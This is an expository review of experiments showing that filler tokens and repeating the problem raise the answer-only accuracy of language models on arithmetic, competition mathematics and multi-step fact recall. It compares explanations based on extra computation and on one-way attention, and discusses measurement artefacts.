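Neither counting filler nor repeating the problem improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 on either problem set. GPT-4.1 gained about two points on competition problems from repetition. The settings were chosen for Claude and may hide small gains in other models. On the full set of arithmetic expressions, GPT-4.1 does best when the problem is stated twice, scoring 16.5%, compared with 15.3% when it is stated once and 15.1% when it is stated ten times.

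It is also unclear from these figures which model benefits most. Stating the problem five times raises Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.2%, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5's from 20.9% to 26.1%. Opus gains more percentage points, but Sonnet's relative gain is larger, at 25% compared with 13%. The two models also gain on problems of different difficulty. Greenblatt therefore converted the results into answer-only time horizons, and found that repetition lengthened the horizons of models able to use it by a roughly constant factor of about 1.3.

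### Gemini 3 Pro's fall on arithmetic

Gemini 3 Pro has one of the largest gains and by far the largest loss, both on arithmetic. Stating the problem ten times raises its accuracy from 53.2% to 68.3%, while adding a count to 100 lowers it to 31.8%. That drop is too large to be due to chance. But filler doesn't always hurt the model, since adding a count to 300 raises its accuracy on competition problems by seven points.

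The loss may come from the way Greenblatt had to test Gemini 3 Pro, because users cannot turn off its reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the workaround. Greenblatt prefilled the reply through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and counted any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. The prompt also contained twenty solved examples instead of ten, because this made the Gemini models reason much less often. However, the models still returned reasoning at much higher rates with some amounts of filler or repetition.

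If the count to 100 had this effect on arithmetic, part of the drop would come from disqualified answers rather than wrong ones. This is a guess, because Greenblatt does not report how many answers were disqualified. A result from Baherwani and colleagues gives it some support. They tested the related Gemini 3 Flash on the same kind of expressions, and a count to 100 raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 61.7%.

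The workaround could instead inflate Gemini's scores if the model sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter did not pass the reasoning on. Greenblatt estimated a bit under a 10% chance that something like this had seriously inflated them. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit hardly changed the results. The model also scored at or near chance on questions that should require written reasoning.

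### What the controls rule out

Opus 4.5 doesn't need numbers in the filler to benefit from it. On the competition problems, it scored 51% with counting to 300, 50% with a string of dots, and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, the mock Latin used as placeholder text. Greenblatt tested the dots and lorem ipsum because counting might have helped through the numbers themselves, which could prime the model for calculation or give it ready-made vectors for the quantities it needs.

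The instruction that comes with the filler doesn't cause the gain either, since announcing filler without supplying it left Opus 4.5's accuracy at 45.8%. Repeating the problem is further evidence, because it produces a gain of about the same size with a quite different prompt that has no instruction about extra space.

Extra text might also help merely by making clearer what sort of reply the experimenter wants, and worked examples guard against this possibility. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports a case where something like this may have happened. Opus 4.5 had to add two recalled facts, such as an atomic number and somebody's age at death. Without any examples, it got 64.7% right when the question appeared once and 84.7% when it appeared five times. Adding ten examples to the prompt with the question repeated five times raised accuracy only to 85.7%, so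 repetition could take the place of the examples. Greenblatt doesn't know why. In the mathematics study, every format included ten examples, so the gains there come on top of whatever the examples provide.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples, filler still raised accuracy after they blocked the filler positions from reading the question or anything else before them. This gain must have a different source, because those positions could not have computed anything about the problem.

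One way to test this in Opus 4.5 would be to put the filler before the question. A reader of Greenblatt's post asked about this, but the study did not test it. Brauer and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and the gain disappeared. Opus 4.5 seems likely to behave the same way, but outside researchers cannot check directly because they lack access to its internals.

### Does only the arithmetic benefit?

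The larger gains on arithmetic suggest that filler and repetition might help only with calculation. Most of the competition problems also involve some calculation. In the octopus problem, the hard part for a person is working out which numbers to multiply. A language model may choose the right numbers easily but get 7 × 5 × 3 wrong. If so, extra tokens could raise its score on a problem that seems to test insight by helping only with the multiplication.

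Greenblatt found gains on word problems whose arithmetic is trivial for people, but points out that these gains don't settle whether extra tokens help with more than arithmetic, because the study does not separate the calculation from the rest of the problem. One could rewrite the competition problems so that the calculation is trivial for the model as well, and see whether the gain remains. Greenblatt guessed that extra tokens do help with more than arithmetic.

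Results on chained recall make that guess more plausible. Greenblatt asked questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" To answer, the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, but it doesn't have to calculate anything. Some other questions include a simple sum, such as adding an atomic number to 1900 to get the year of a Nobel Prize.

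On questions with two steps, counting to 300 raised Opus 4's accuracy from 17% to 31% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 46% to 60%. With three steps, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% to 34%, but Opus 4 only from 5% to 7%. The occasional easy addition is unlikely to explain gains this large, so filler can help with recall too. It is still unknown whether filler also helps a model find the right approach to a competition problem.

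### Could the models have memorised the answers?

Greenblatt suspects that most of the competition problems appear somewhere in the models' training data, though usually without the answer close by. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 solve fewer problems as the estimated difficulty rises in each of the three groups of sources, which is evidence against widespread memorisation. When each problem is stated five times, Opus 4.5 solves about half of those that would take a strong high school contestant three to four minutes. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the difficulty and time, with a budget of 4,000 reasoning tokens for each estimate.

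Some memorisation would not necessarily produce a gain from filler. A model that knows an answer by heart will tend to get the problem right with or without filler, so the problem adds nothing to the gain. A half-memorised answer could add to it if the model can retrieve the answer only with extra tokens. One can't dismiss this possibility, since filler helps models recall facts.

The arithmetic results avoid this weakness because a program generated the expressions at random, so there was no published answer key to memorise. The gains on arithmetic are also larger. Baherwani and colleagues generated 1,000 new expressions of the same type and got nearly the same result for Opus 4.5. Counting to 100 raised accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0%, compared with 46.8% to 58.7% in Greenblatt's experiment. They put the filler in the model's reply, while Greenblatt put it in the user's message, so the gain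 does not depend on which of the two contains the filler.

### The dispute over "meta-cognition"

Greenblatt concluded that these models can do "(very basic) meta-cognition", which usually means thinking about one's own thinking, without a chain of thought. Greenblatt argued that a filler token such as "217" gives the model no instructions about what to compute, so the model must somehow determine what to work on at that position. Greenblatt found it troubling that models had had this ability since Claude Opus 3 and that researchers had noticed it only long afterwards.

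Several readers objected to the term "meta-cognition". One thought the models were simply using the extra positions to do more operations in parallel. Greenblatt answered that even this requires deciding what to think about at a given token, probably with some flexibility.

Another reader proposed an alternative based on how models reason in writing, where they look back at what they have tried and then try something else. Training might have carried this habit over to the internal vectors, so that the computation at each position takes account of what earlier positions did and attempts a different approach. Filler would then work a little like giving the model several tries at the problem and keeping the best one, without any part of the network needing to plan how to use the space.

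Greenblatt accepted that the explanation might be something like this. Greenblatt had used "meta-cognition" to mean "somewhat flexibly deciding what to think about", at least in some cases, and more loosely to mean that the models had an internal sophistication that people might not expect. The claim was not precise or strong, and in hindsight another word would have been better.

Much of the disagreement is about how flexible the process is. A network could learn one fixed routine for any monotonous text after a question, such as continuing whatever calculation the question had started. It would then score higher with filler without choosing what to compute. Showing flexibility would require evidence that the network computes different things at the same filler positions when the task requires it, and accuracy scores can't provide that evidence.

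## Why repeating the question helps: one-way attention against extra computation

There are two main explanations for why repeating the question helps. The extra-computation account is that the second copy adds token positions, as filler does, and the network uses them for parallel work. The access account is that attention is one-way, so the network has to process the first words of the question without access to the last ones. In the second copy, it can use the whole question when it processes each word.

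### Finding the 25th name

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) proposed the access account and designed a task to demonstrate it. The prompt lists 50 names, starting with Dale Lopez, Peter Sanchez and Allen Harris, and then asks "What's the 25th name?" The answer is Paul Sanchez.

At "Paul Sanchez", the network can read the 24 earlier names, so it could work out that this is number 25. But nothing up to that point indicates that the number will matter, since the question could just as well have been how many people on the list are called Harris. If the vector at "Paul Sanchez" doesn't hold the count, the network has to find the 25th name at the answer position. There it can read all 50 names, but only as it processed them before reading the question.

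Now suppose the prompt gives the list and the question twice. When the network processes the second "Paul Sanchez", it can use the words "25th name" from the first copy. It can compare the name's place in the list with the number in the question and record a match, so at the answer position it only has to find that match. This is only one possible explanation, because Leviathan and colleagues did not look inside the models. In their tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, found the right name 21.33% of the time with one copy and 97.33% with two.

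A reader of *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* described how the same thing might happen in a mathematics problem. A bag contains red and blue marbles, and someone draws two. The probability that both are red is 1/5, as is the probability that both are blue. How many marbles are in the bag? Because the two probabilities are equal, there are as many red marbles as blue ones, which makes it much easier to find the answer, six. The network processes the first 1/5 without this information when it reads the problem once, but if the problem is repeated, it has the information from the start of the second copy.

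### Seventy tests without reasoning

Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models in February and March 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used five published benchmarks, which cover school science, mathematics and general knowledge, and two tasks of their own. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks in two versions, one with the question first and one with the answer options first, which made ten tests per model and 70 in all.

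Repetition produced 47 wins and no losses in 70 tests. A difference counted as a win or a loss if its p-value was below 0.1. That threshold is lenient, but chance alone would produce only about seven such differences in 70 tests, roughly half of them losses.

Their own two tasks, the name list and one that involves finding the name between two others, make up 14 of the 70 tests. They designed both to show the benefit of repetition, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary questions. Repetition still won at least 33 of the 56 tests on published benchmarks.

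The best evidence for the access account is the effect of order. One question asks which of four combinations is a mixture rather than a compound, and the right option is "oxygen and nitrogen in air". If the options come first, the network has to process this phrase before it reaches the question. If the question comes first, the network can use it when processing each option. The access account therefore predicts that repetition will help more when the options come first, and this is what Leviathan and colleagues found. Extra positions alone seem unlikely to produce this difference, since both orders contain the same words.

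When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the question made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They had expected this because a chain of thought often begins by restating the question, so the model supplies the second copy itself. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. Repeating the question added 3.1 points on average when the prompt asked for a direct answer and 0.7 when it allowed reasoning. Extra computation can also explain this pattern, because a chain of thought gives the model many more positions to compute at.

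In these tests, Leviathan and colleagues asked the models not to reason but did not make them begin with the answer, as Greenblatt pointed out in a comment. A model could therefore have written a few steps first. However, repeating the question did not make the replies longer, so it probably did not help by prompting more written reasoning.

### Earlier and mixed results

Before these tests, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the words "Read the question again:" and a second copy after the question. They gave both explanations for why this might help: it lets the model read the question in both directions, and it spends more computation on the input. The extra positions add width and no layers, although the paper compares the extra computation to making the network deeper "horizontally".

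Repeating the question raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, without a chain of thought, by an average of 3.8 points across seven sets of arithmetic problems. On one set, MultiArith, accuracy rose from 31% to 42%. ChatGPT's results were more mixed, and on some sets it did worse with the second copy. It also often wrote out its working on mathematics problems without being asked, which is why it matters whether an experimenter enforces an immediate answer.

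Part of the gain may have come from the phrase that introduced the second copy of the question. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, ChatGPT scored 77.8% with one copy of the question, 78.1% with two copies, and 79.5% with "Read the question again:" between them. These differences are small for a test of 1,319 problems, but neither account predicts that an introductory phrase would matter.

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) found in *Asking Again and Again* that repeating the question did not significantly raise accuracy. They gave five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, questions from three reading-comprehension datasets and stated each question one, three or five times. A test on the pooled results gave a p-value of 0.70.

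In their main format, the passage comes before the question, and they repeated only the question. No copy of the passage followed the question, so the network could not use the question when processing the passage. The access account therefore predicts little gain here, and the null result is not evidence against it.

Results from another prompt format are more of a problem for the one-way attention explanation. This format put the question both before and after the passage, so the model could read every word of the passage with the question already in its context. Accuracy was about the same as with the question only at the end. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o-mini scored 56% when the question appeared once before and once after the passage, and 58% when it appeared only after.

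Perhaps better access to the text can't help much on these tasks. To answer a question about a short passage, the model can search the passage directly from the answer position, without first computing counts or comparisons at the words in it. On SQuAD, the easiest of the three sets, GPT-4o-mini already scored 99% when the question appeared once. Shaier and colleagues also accepted any reply that contained the right answer, so the models could write other text first.

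More recent results also vary by model. In tests without reasoning in *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which compares models across 43 languages, repeating the prompt helped a GPT model but not Claude Haiku.

### Dots in place of the second copy

Leviathan and colleagues also tested whether extra computation explains the gain. They replaced the second copy with enough dots to keep the prompt the same length, then added an instruction to ignore the dots and answer the question above. Accuracy did not improve, so in these models the gain from repetition came from the words in the second copy rather than the extra length.

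This result doesn't apply to models that can use filler. Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, were also in Greenblatt's filler tests on competition problems, where they gained little or nothing. So the dots probably failed because these models could make little use of extra token positions, not because such positions are useless in general. The instruction to ignore the dots is a less likely cause, because Opus 4.5 gained just as much from filler when the prompt described it as distractor tokens.

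The results for GPT-4o suggest that access to the whole question can help by itself. Repeating the question raised its accuracy in the tests by Leviathan and colleagues but not on Greenblatt's mathematics problems, where filler did not help either. A model that cannot use extra positions for calculation may still benefit from processing a list twice.

### Filler in the strongest models

Greenblatt found that repeating the question and counting to 300 helped Opus 4.5, one of the models that gained most reliably, about equally on competition mathematics problems. Both methods add token positions, but only repetition also gives the model the words of the question again. If the extra positions and the repeated words both mattered, repetition should have clearly beaten counting. The access account therefore explains little of the gain on these problems, unless the two benefits overlap so much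 that having one makes the other redundant.

The arithmetic results are also evidence against the access account, which would predict a smaller gain on arithmetic than on word problems. Opus 4.5 gained more on arithmetic. In a word problem, a late sentence can change the meaning of an early one, whereas in Greenblatt's expressions, the numbers for each bracketed operation come before its closing bracket. By the time the network reaches that bracket, it can read everything it needs for the operation, even in the first copy. The worked examples in the prompt have also already made the task clear.

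The access account could also explain why filler helps, since filler positions come after the whole question and so let the network process it with access to every word. Brauer and colleagues found that filler positions do read from the question and pass information on to the answer. But if access means only this, the account no longer differs from the extra-computation account, which also requires the extra positions to come after the question. The remaining disagreement is whether those positions have to contain the question's own words.

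The repeated words might help even if they are not strictly necessary. In a second copy of the name list, each name has its own position, and the token there determines what the network should check. With dots, the network would have to assign a name to each dot using only the dot's position. The small model trained on 3SUM had to solve the same problem when it matched dots to pairs of inputs. A capable model may have learned to divide work among identical tokens, while a weaker one may still need the words as a guide. This conjecture would explain why repetition helps more reliably in weaker models such as Qwen3-235B, and why filler works about as well in the strongest ones, but accuracy scores cannot confirm it.

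Neither account covers the gain that Baherwani and colleagues found with filler that could not read the question.

### What a third or tenth copy would show

The simplest form of the access account predicts that one repeat is enough, because the model can already attend to the whole question while processing each word of the second copy. But a third copy raised Opus 4.5's score by another 3.4 points on arithmetic and 2.1 on competition problems. Extra computation could explain these gains, but so could the access account.

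Words in the second copy can read the whole question, but many of the vectors they read come from the first copy, where the network computed them without the later words. A third copy can read the second copy's vectors, which can draw on the whole question. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) describes a related effect. In the last of *k* copies, a word can read *k* − 1 copies in full and its own copy only up to itself. One-way attention therefore restricts one of the two copies when *k* = 2, but only one of the ten when *k* = 10. As *k* grows, the result gets closer to full two-way attention, with smaller improvements each time.

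The extra-computation account also predicts a gain that grows quickly and then levels off, since each copy adds positions and the model eventually can't use more. So this pattern doesn't favour either account. In the tests by Leviathan and colleagues, three copies often did much better than two on the two tasks they designed themselves, the name list and one other, where access is the more plausible explanation. On most other tasks, two and three copies did about equally well.

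A decline in accuracy after many copies doesn't help decide between the two accounts either. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K peaked at two or three readings and then fell. In their separate check on Llama 2, further copies made the model more likely to repeat the question and, on the whole, less likely to produce the correct answer. Under either account, this tendency to continue a pattern would have to be a side effect.

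It would be more useful to compare three copies of the question with two copies followed by filler as long as the third. Both prompts let the network read the whole question again and have the same number of positions. Equal accuracy would mean that the words of the third copy don't matter, while higher accuracy with three copies, in a model that can use filler, would mean that they contribute something.

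### Separating the two accounts

Zhang and colleagues came close to an experiment that would separate the two explanations, but they used models that answer questions about images. These models usually receive the image first, so they process it without access to the question. Repeating the image and the question together raised average scores by 0.8 points across three families of open-weight models.

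To test whether access was the reason, the researchers added a second copy of the image alone. It raised scores by 0.5 points when it came after the question and by 0.4 points when it came before, where the network could not use the question to interpret it. They also put a blank white image between two statements of the question. On reasoning tests, this raised MiniCPM-o 4.5's score by 1.6 points over repeating the question without an image in between, a larger gain than a copy of the real image gave. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the blank image added only 0.1 points, while a copy of the real image added about two.

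Zhang and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms contribute, and the difference between these two models supports this conclusion. But the gains are small, and the prompts allowed written reasoning. Rows of spaces also helped much less than blank images, so the result may not apply to text.

For text, the most direct experiment would let words in the question also attend to the words after them, without adding any tokens. The model would have to be trained for this first, because it has only learned to work with one-way attention. When *Token Prepending* (2024) removed the one-way rule over the input sentence without such training, a model's average score for judging how similar sentences are fell from 76.9 to 43.7. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) describes a light fine-tuning method that makes attention two-way within each part of the prompt and keeps it one-way for the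 reply.

An experimenter could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same data, one with the usual attention and one with two-way attention over the question, and require both to answer at once. The model would have to be one that gains from both repetition and filler under the usual rule. The two accounts then make different predictions for the two-way version:

| Prompt for the two-way model | If access explains the gain | If extra positions explain it |
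| --- | --- | --- |
| Question once | as accurate as the one-way model with the question repeated | no better than the one-way model with the question once |
| Question repeated | little further gain | about the usual gain from repetition |
| Question once, then filler | little further gain | about the usual gain from filler |

If both mechanisms contribute, the results would fall in between, and the size of the gap in each row would show how much each mechanism matters for a given task. The experiment should therefore include name lists, where access ought to matter most, and arithmetic, where it ought to matter least.

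Fine-tuning a model large enough to use filler would be expensive, since DeepSeek V3, one such model, has 671 billion parameters. A cheaper test is to prompt the model with "What's the 25th name?" both before and after the list. This adds only a few tokens and lets the model process each name with the question already in context. If it raises accuracy as much as repeating the whole prompt, but filler as long as the second copy does not, then access to the question while reading the list is enough to explain the gain on that task.

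## How the gain depends on the model, the task and the filler text

Greenblatt's mathematics tests used two kinds of problem and, for most models, one kind of filler. In two studies from July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues compared more kinds of filler text, and Brauer and colleagues looked for gains on other tasks in open-weight models.

### Thirteen models on two kinds of calculation

Baherwani and colleagues used three tasks with 1,000 problems each. The first is nested arithmetic of the kind Greenblatt used in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. The second is multiplying two four-digit numbers. They chose four digits because most models get over 90% of three-digit products right without reasoning, while five-digit products are too hard for them. In the third, the model counts the different variables that a short piece of code assigns values to. Most of the strongest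 models already do this almost perfectly, so the comparison between models covers only the two calculation tasks.

Each prompt included ten solved examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens) appeared before "Answer:" in every example and in the model's own reply. The table shows ten of the 13 models, with their accuracy without filler (in per cent) and the change when filler was added (in percentage points).

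| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | +0.1 | 98.5 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
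| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | +0.2 | 31.5 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |

Changes of two or three points may be noise. Baherwani and colleagues describe their error margins as 95% intervals, but the 1.6-point margin on Opus 4.5's score of 45.8% is one standard error for 1,000 problems, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, shows no significant change on either task, although its predecessor, GLM-4.7, seems to gain a little on multiplication.

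Four of the seven open-weight models in the study clearly gained on multiplication, but none did on arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 improved by 7.3 points on multiplication and not at all on arithmetic. Since a model's gain can differ even between two calculation tasks, it makes little sense to sort models into those that can use filler and those that cannot.

### Discarded answers

The largest apparent gain in the study, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic with filler, is probably mostly an artefact. This model does not accept prefilling, so it could write out its reasoning before answering. It did so in about 90% of its outputs with filler, despite instructions not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs because they no longer measured answer-only accuracy. Since models are more likely to write out reasoning on hard problems, the remaining problems were easier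 than average.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model can answer 500 of 1,000 problems correctly without written reasoning and gets the other 500 wrong. It writes out reasoning on 410 of the problems it could answer directly and on 490 of the others. After the experimenter discards these 900 outputs, 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones remain. Measured accuracy is 90% instead of 50%, even if the filler had no effect.

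Opus 4.5 accepts prefilling, so Baherwani and colleagues could test it with and without a prefilled count. When they asked the model to write the count itself, it added reasoning in about 61% of outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest. When they prefilled the count and "Answer:", it reasoned in fewer than 1% of outputs and scored 57.0%. Without prefilling, its measured gain on arithmetic would have been 21.6 points instead of 11.2.

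The error margins indicate roughly how many answers were left for Opus 4.6. A margin of 3.1 points at 91.7% corresponds to about 80 answers, and a margin of 2.4 points at 61.7% to about 400, so each accuracy figure seems to describe a different, easier part of the 1,000 problems. On multiplication, where Opus 4.6 rose from 65.7% to 72.8%, both margins fit a full set of 1,000 answers, so the 7.1-point gain is probably genuine, or at least much less distorted. By the same method, GPT-5.2's 3.0-point gain on arithmetic compares a full set of answers without filler with only about half the set with filler.

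Researchers have no fully satisfactory way to test a model that does not accept prefilling. Discarding the outputs that contain reasoning, as Baherwani and colleagues did, overstates accuracy, while counting them as wrong, as Greenblatt did for the Gemini models, understates it. Filler can change how often a model writes out its reasoning, so the size of the error may differ with and without filler, and part of the measured gain or loss would then come from the scoring rule. Researchers could compare only the problems that the model answered without written reasoning in both conditions, though these too would be easier than average.

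### Open-weight models on facts and equations

Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on four tasks, each with an intermediate result that they could later look for inside the network. Each prompt included five solved examples with the same filler as the real question. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
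| Add two recalled atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give one letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

A typical question in the letter task asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The model has to recall "Chandigarh" and then answer "h". Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations task, so the two models' results in the last row are not comparable.

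The figures with filler come from filler lengths that worked well, so the gains look slightly larger than they would at a length fixed in advance. This matters most for DeepSeek V3's three-point gain on adding atomic numbers, and little for the equations, where every length Brauer and colleagues tried gave a significant gain.

DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the systems of equations in this task but only three on adding two atomic numbers. The addition looks much better suited to filler, because the model can recall both numbers in parallel, while each step in solving the equations needs the result of the one before. For example, the model might be given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, along with some irrelevant definitions, and have to find 3da − 79. It has to double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, multiply by 3 to get 243, and subtract 79 to get 164.

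This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if filler helped only with work that visibly splits into parallel parts. It is still consistent with the limit on depth, because DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the systems without filler, so it has enough layers for at least some chains of this length. Filler may help it complete each step in fewer layers, or search in parallel for the right definitions among the irrelevant ones, but the accuracy figures do not show which.

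Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 trained to reason in writing, also gained. Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning by prefilling an empty reasoning section. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on adding atomic numbers and from 31% to 46% on the equations. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, the model gained nothing on nested arithmetic, which also requires a chain of calculations. The two studies also used different prompts and filler, so the task alone may not explain the different results.

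Kimi K2.5 can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues showed it examples with filler followed by an answer and told it not to reason in words. It followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts on the equations. In most of the others it skipped the dots or wrote the wrong number, and in only 1% did it reason in words. When it followed the format, its accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25. Leaving out the other attempts could have introduced some selection bias here too, but the gain from counting is close to the gain with prefilled filler, which doesn't have this problem.

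Qwen 3 480B, another large open-weight model, gained only on the letter task, from 43% to 47%, and not on addition. It is about as large as the models that gained more, so size alone does not produce the ability to benefit from extra text.

### Chains of recalled facts

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* shows how the gain changes as fact questions require more steps. In one three-step question, the model must name the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro answers correctly with filler.

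Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. Opus 4.5 answers 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it can reason in writing. Its errors when it answers without written reasoning therefore come from failing to combine facts it knows.

With a count to 300 as filler, Gemini 3 Pro nearly doubled its accuracy on three-step questions, to 34%. Opus 4 gained about as much as Gemini on two-step questions but hardly anything on three-step ones. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. GPT-4 scored only 9.7% on two-step questions, even in the best format Greenblatt tried. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5 on these multi-step questions, although Opus 4.5 did better on mathematics.

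The need to recall facts limits accuracy, as does the number of steps. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 only had to match text at each step instead of recalling facts. It answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly and over 75% of the four-step ones. Accuracy also seems to depend on how well known the facts are. On two-step questions with more familiar facts, Opus 4 scored 52% with filler, compared with 31% on the standard set. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse on the familiar ones, and Greenblatt could not establish why.

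Filler can greatly raise accuracy on a single question. In one example from this study, models had to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in 20% of tries without filler and 80% with it. Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 tries. The question is easier than most of its kind. On a larger set of similar questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% with filler and Opus 4.5 scored 7% with the question repeated.

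### How much room a task leaves

Across these studies, filler raises accuracy only when the task is neither far too hard for the model nor one it already gets right almost every time. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that already gets 96% right can gain at most four percentage points.

Odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one, give a fairer comparison than percentage points. On arithmetic, Gemini 3 Flash's odds rose about 55%, from 1.04 to 1.61. On multiplication, they rose about 35%, from 24 to about 32. These increases are much closer in size than the gains of 10.7 and 1.0 percentage points. The multiplication gain comes from a drop from about 40 errors to about 30, so chance could explain that gain or the difference between the two increases.

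Accuracy gains are also small when a model starts near zero. A 50% increase in the odds takes a model from 50% to 60%, but from 10% to only 14%, and from 1% to 1.5%. A test of 1,000 problems would be too small to detect the last of these gains. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it solved 0.9% of the arithmetic problems, and no type of filler made a difference.

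However, low scores do not explain all the missing gains. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 34.5% of the arithmetic problems without filler and 32.7% with it. If its odds of a correct answer had risen by half, roughly as they did on multiplication, it would have reached 44%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started slightly lower, at 31.5%, and gained nearly nine points. Gemini 3 Pro on three-step questions and Kimi K2 on equations both started at 18% and almost doubled their scores. A test can show a gain only if the model can solve some of the problems and fails on others, but meeting this condition does not guarantee that filler will help.

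The existing tasks are becoming too easy for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 gets so many problems right on both of Baherwani and colleagues' calculation tasks that its results are of little use for measuring the effect of filler. On multiplication, it missed about 15 of 1,000 problems without filler and none with it. The newer GPT-6 Astra is even harder to test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that the model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 answer-only benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and that measuring it properly would require longer tasks.

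The filler results in this section include no GPT-6 models, and the newest Claude model they cover is Opus 4.6. Among the Claude models, only Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4 have results that written reasoning distorted little or not at all.

### Filler before the question

Baherwani and colleagues also tested Opus 4.5 with filler, the word "pause" repeated many times, placed before the question. On multiplication, accuracy was 71.8% without filler, 73.4% with filler before the question and 80.7% with filler after it. On arithmetic, accuracy was 45.8% without filler, 44.2% with filler before the question and 52.5% with filler after it. The changes from filler before the question, +1.6 and −1.6 points, are within the range of chance.

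Opus 4.5, like DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, gained only from filler placed after the question. This is the best evidence so far that the gain in Opus 4.5 depends on computation about the question. If extra text helped merely by being present, it should help at least somewhat before the question too. The test can't rule out a cue that works only right before the answer, and filler after the question also increases the distance between the question and "Answer:".

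Removing the sentence that announced the filler made almost no difference, as in Greenblatt's test. Accuracy without it was 80.8% on multiplication and 51.7% on arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 wrote the pauses itself, it scored 82.0% and 53.5%, about one point more on each task than with prefilled pauses. Baherwani and colleagues call this the most effective set-up, but a one-point difference is too small to confirm that.

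Filler must also come before the cue to answer. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) compared filler placed before and after "Answer:" and found that accuracy dropped sharply when it came after. A model that has just read a long row of spaces is likely to continue with another space instead of the answer.

### What the filler consists of

Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 types of filler, each cut to about the same number of tokens. The types included counting, Fibonacci numbers, the digits of pi, random numbers, the alphabet, lists of animals and fruits, lorem ipsum, and rows of dots.

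For Opus 4.5, the choice of filler text doesn't matter much. Almost every type improved accuracy on both calculation tasks, and none lowered it. Counting helped most, adding 11.2 points on arithmetic compared with 6.7 for repeated pauses. Random tokens improved arithmetic but not multiplication. In Greenblatt's earlier test on competition problems, dots, lorem ipsum and counting worked equally well.

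For Qwen3-235B, the best type of filler depends on how many solved examples the prompt contains. Random numbers and the digits of pi made its multiplication worse in prompts with no solved examples (zero-shot), but raised accuracy in prompts with ten. More generally, the types that did the most harm without examples were the best with five or ten, and the best types without examples became the worst.

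This may be because digits after a multiplication problem look like part of the problem or like an answer. From solved examples, the model could learn to ignore them. That would explain why digit filler stops lowering accuracy, but not why it becomes the best type of filler.

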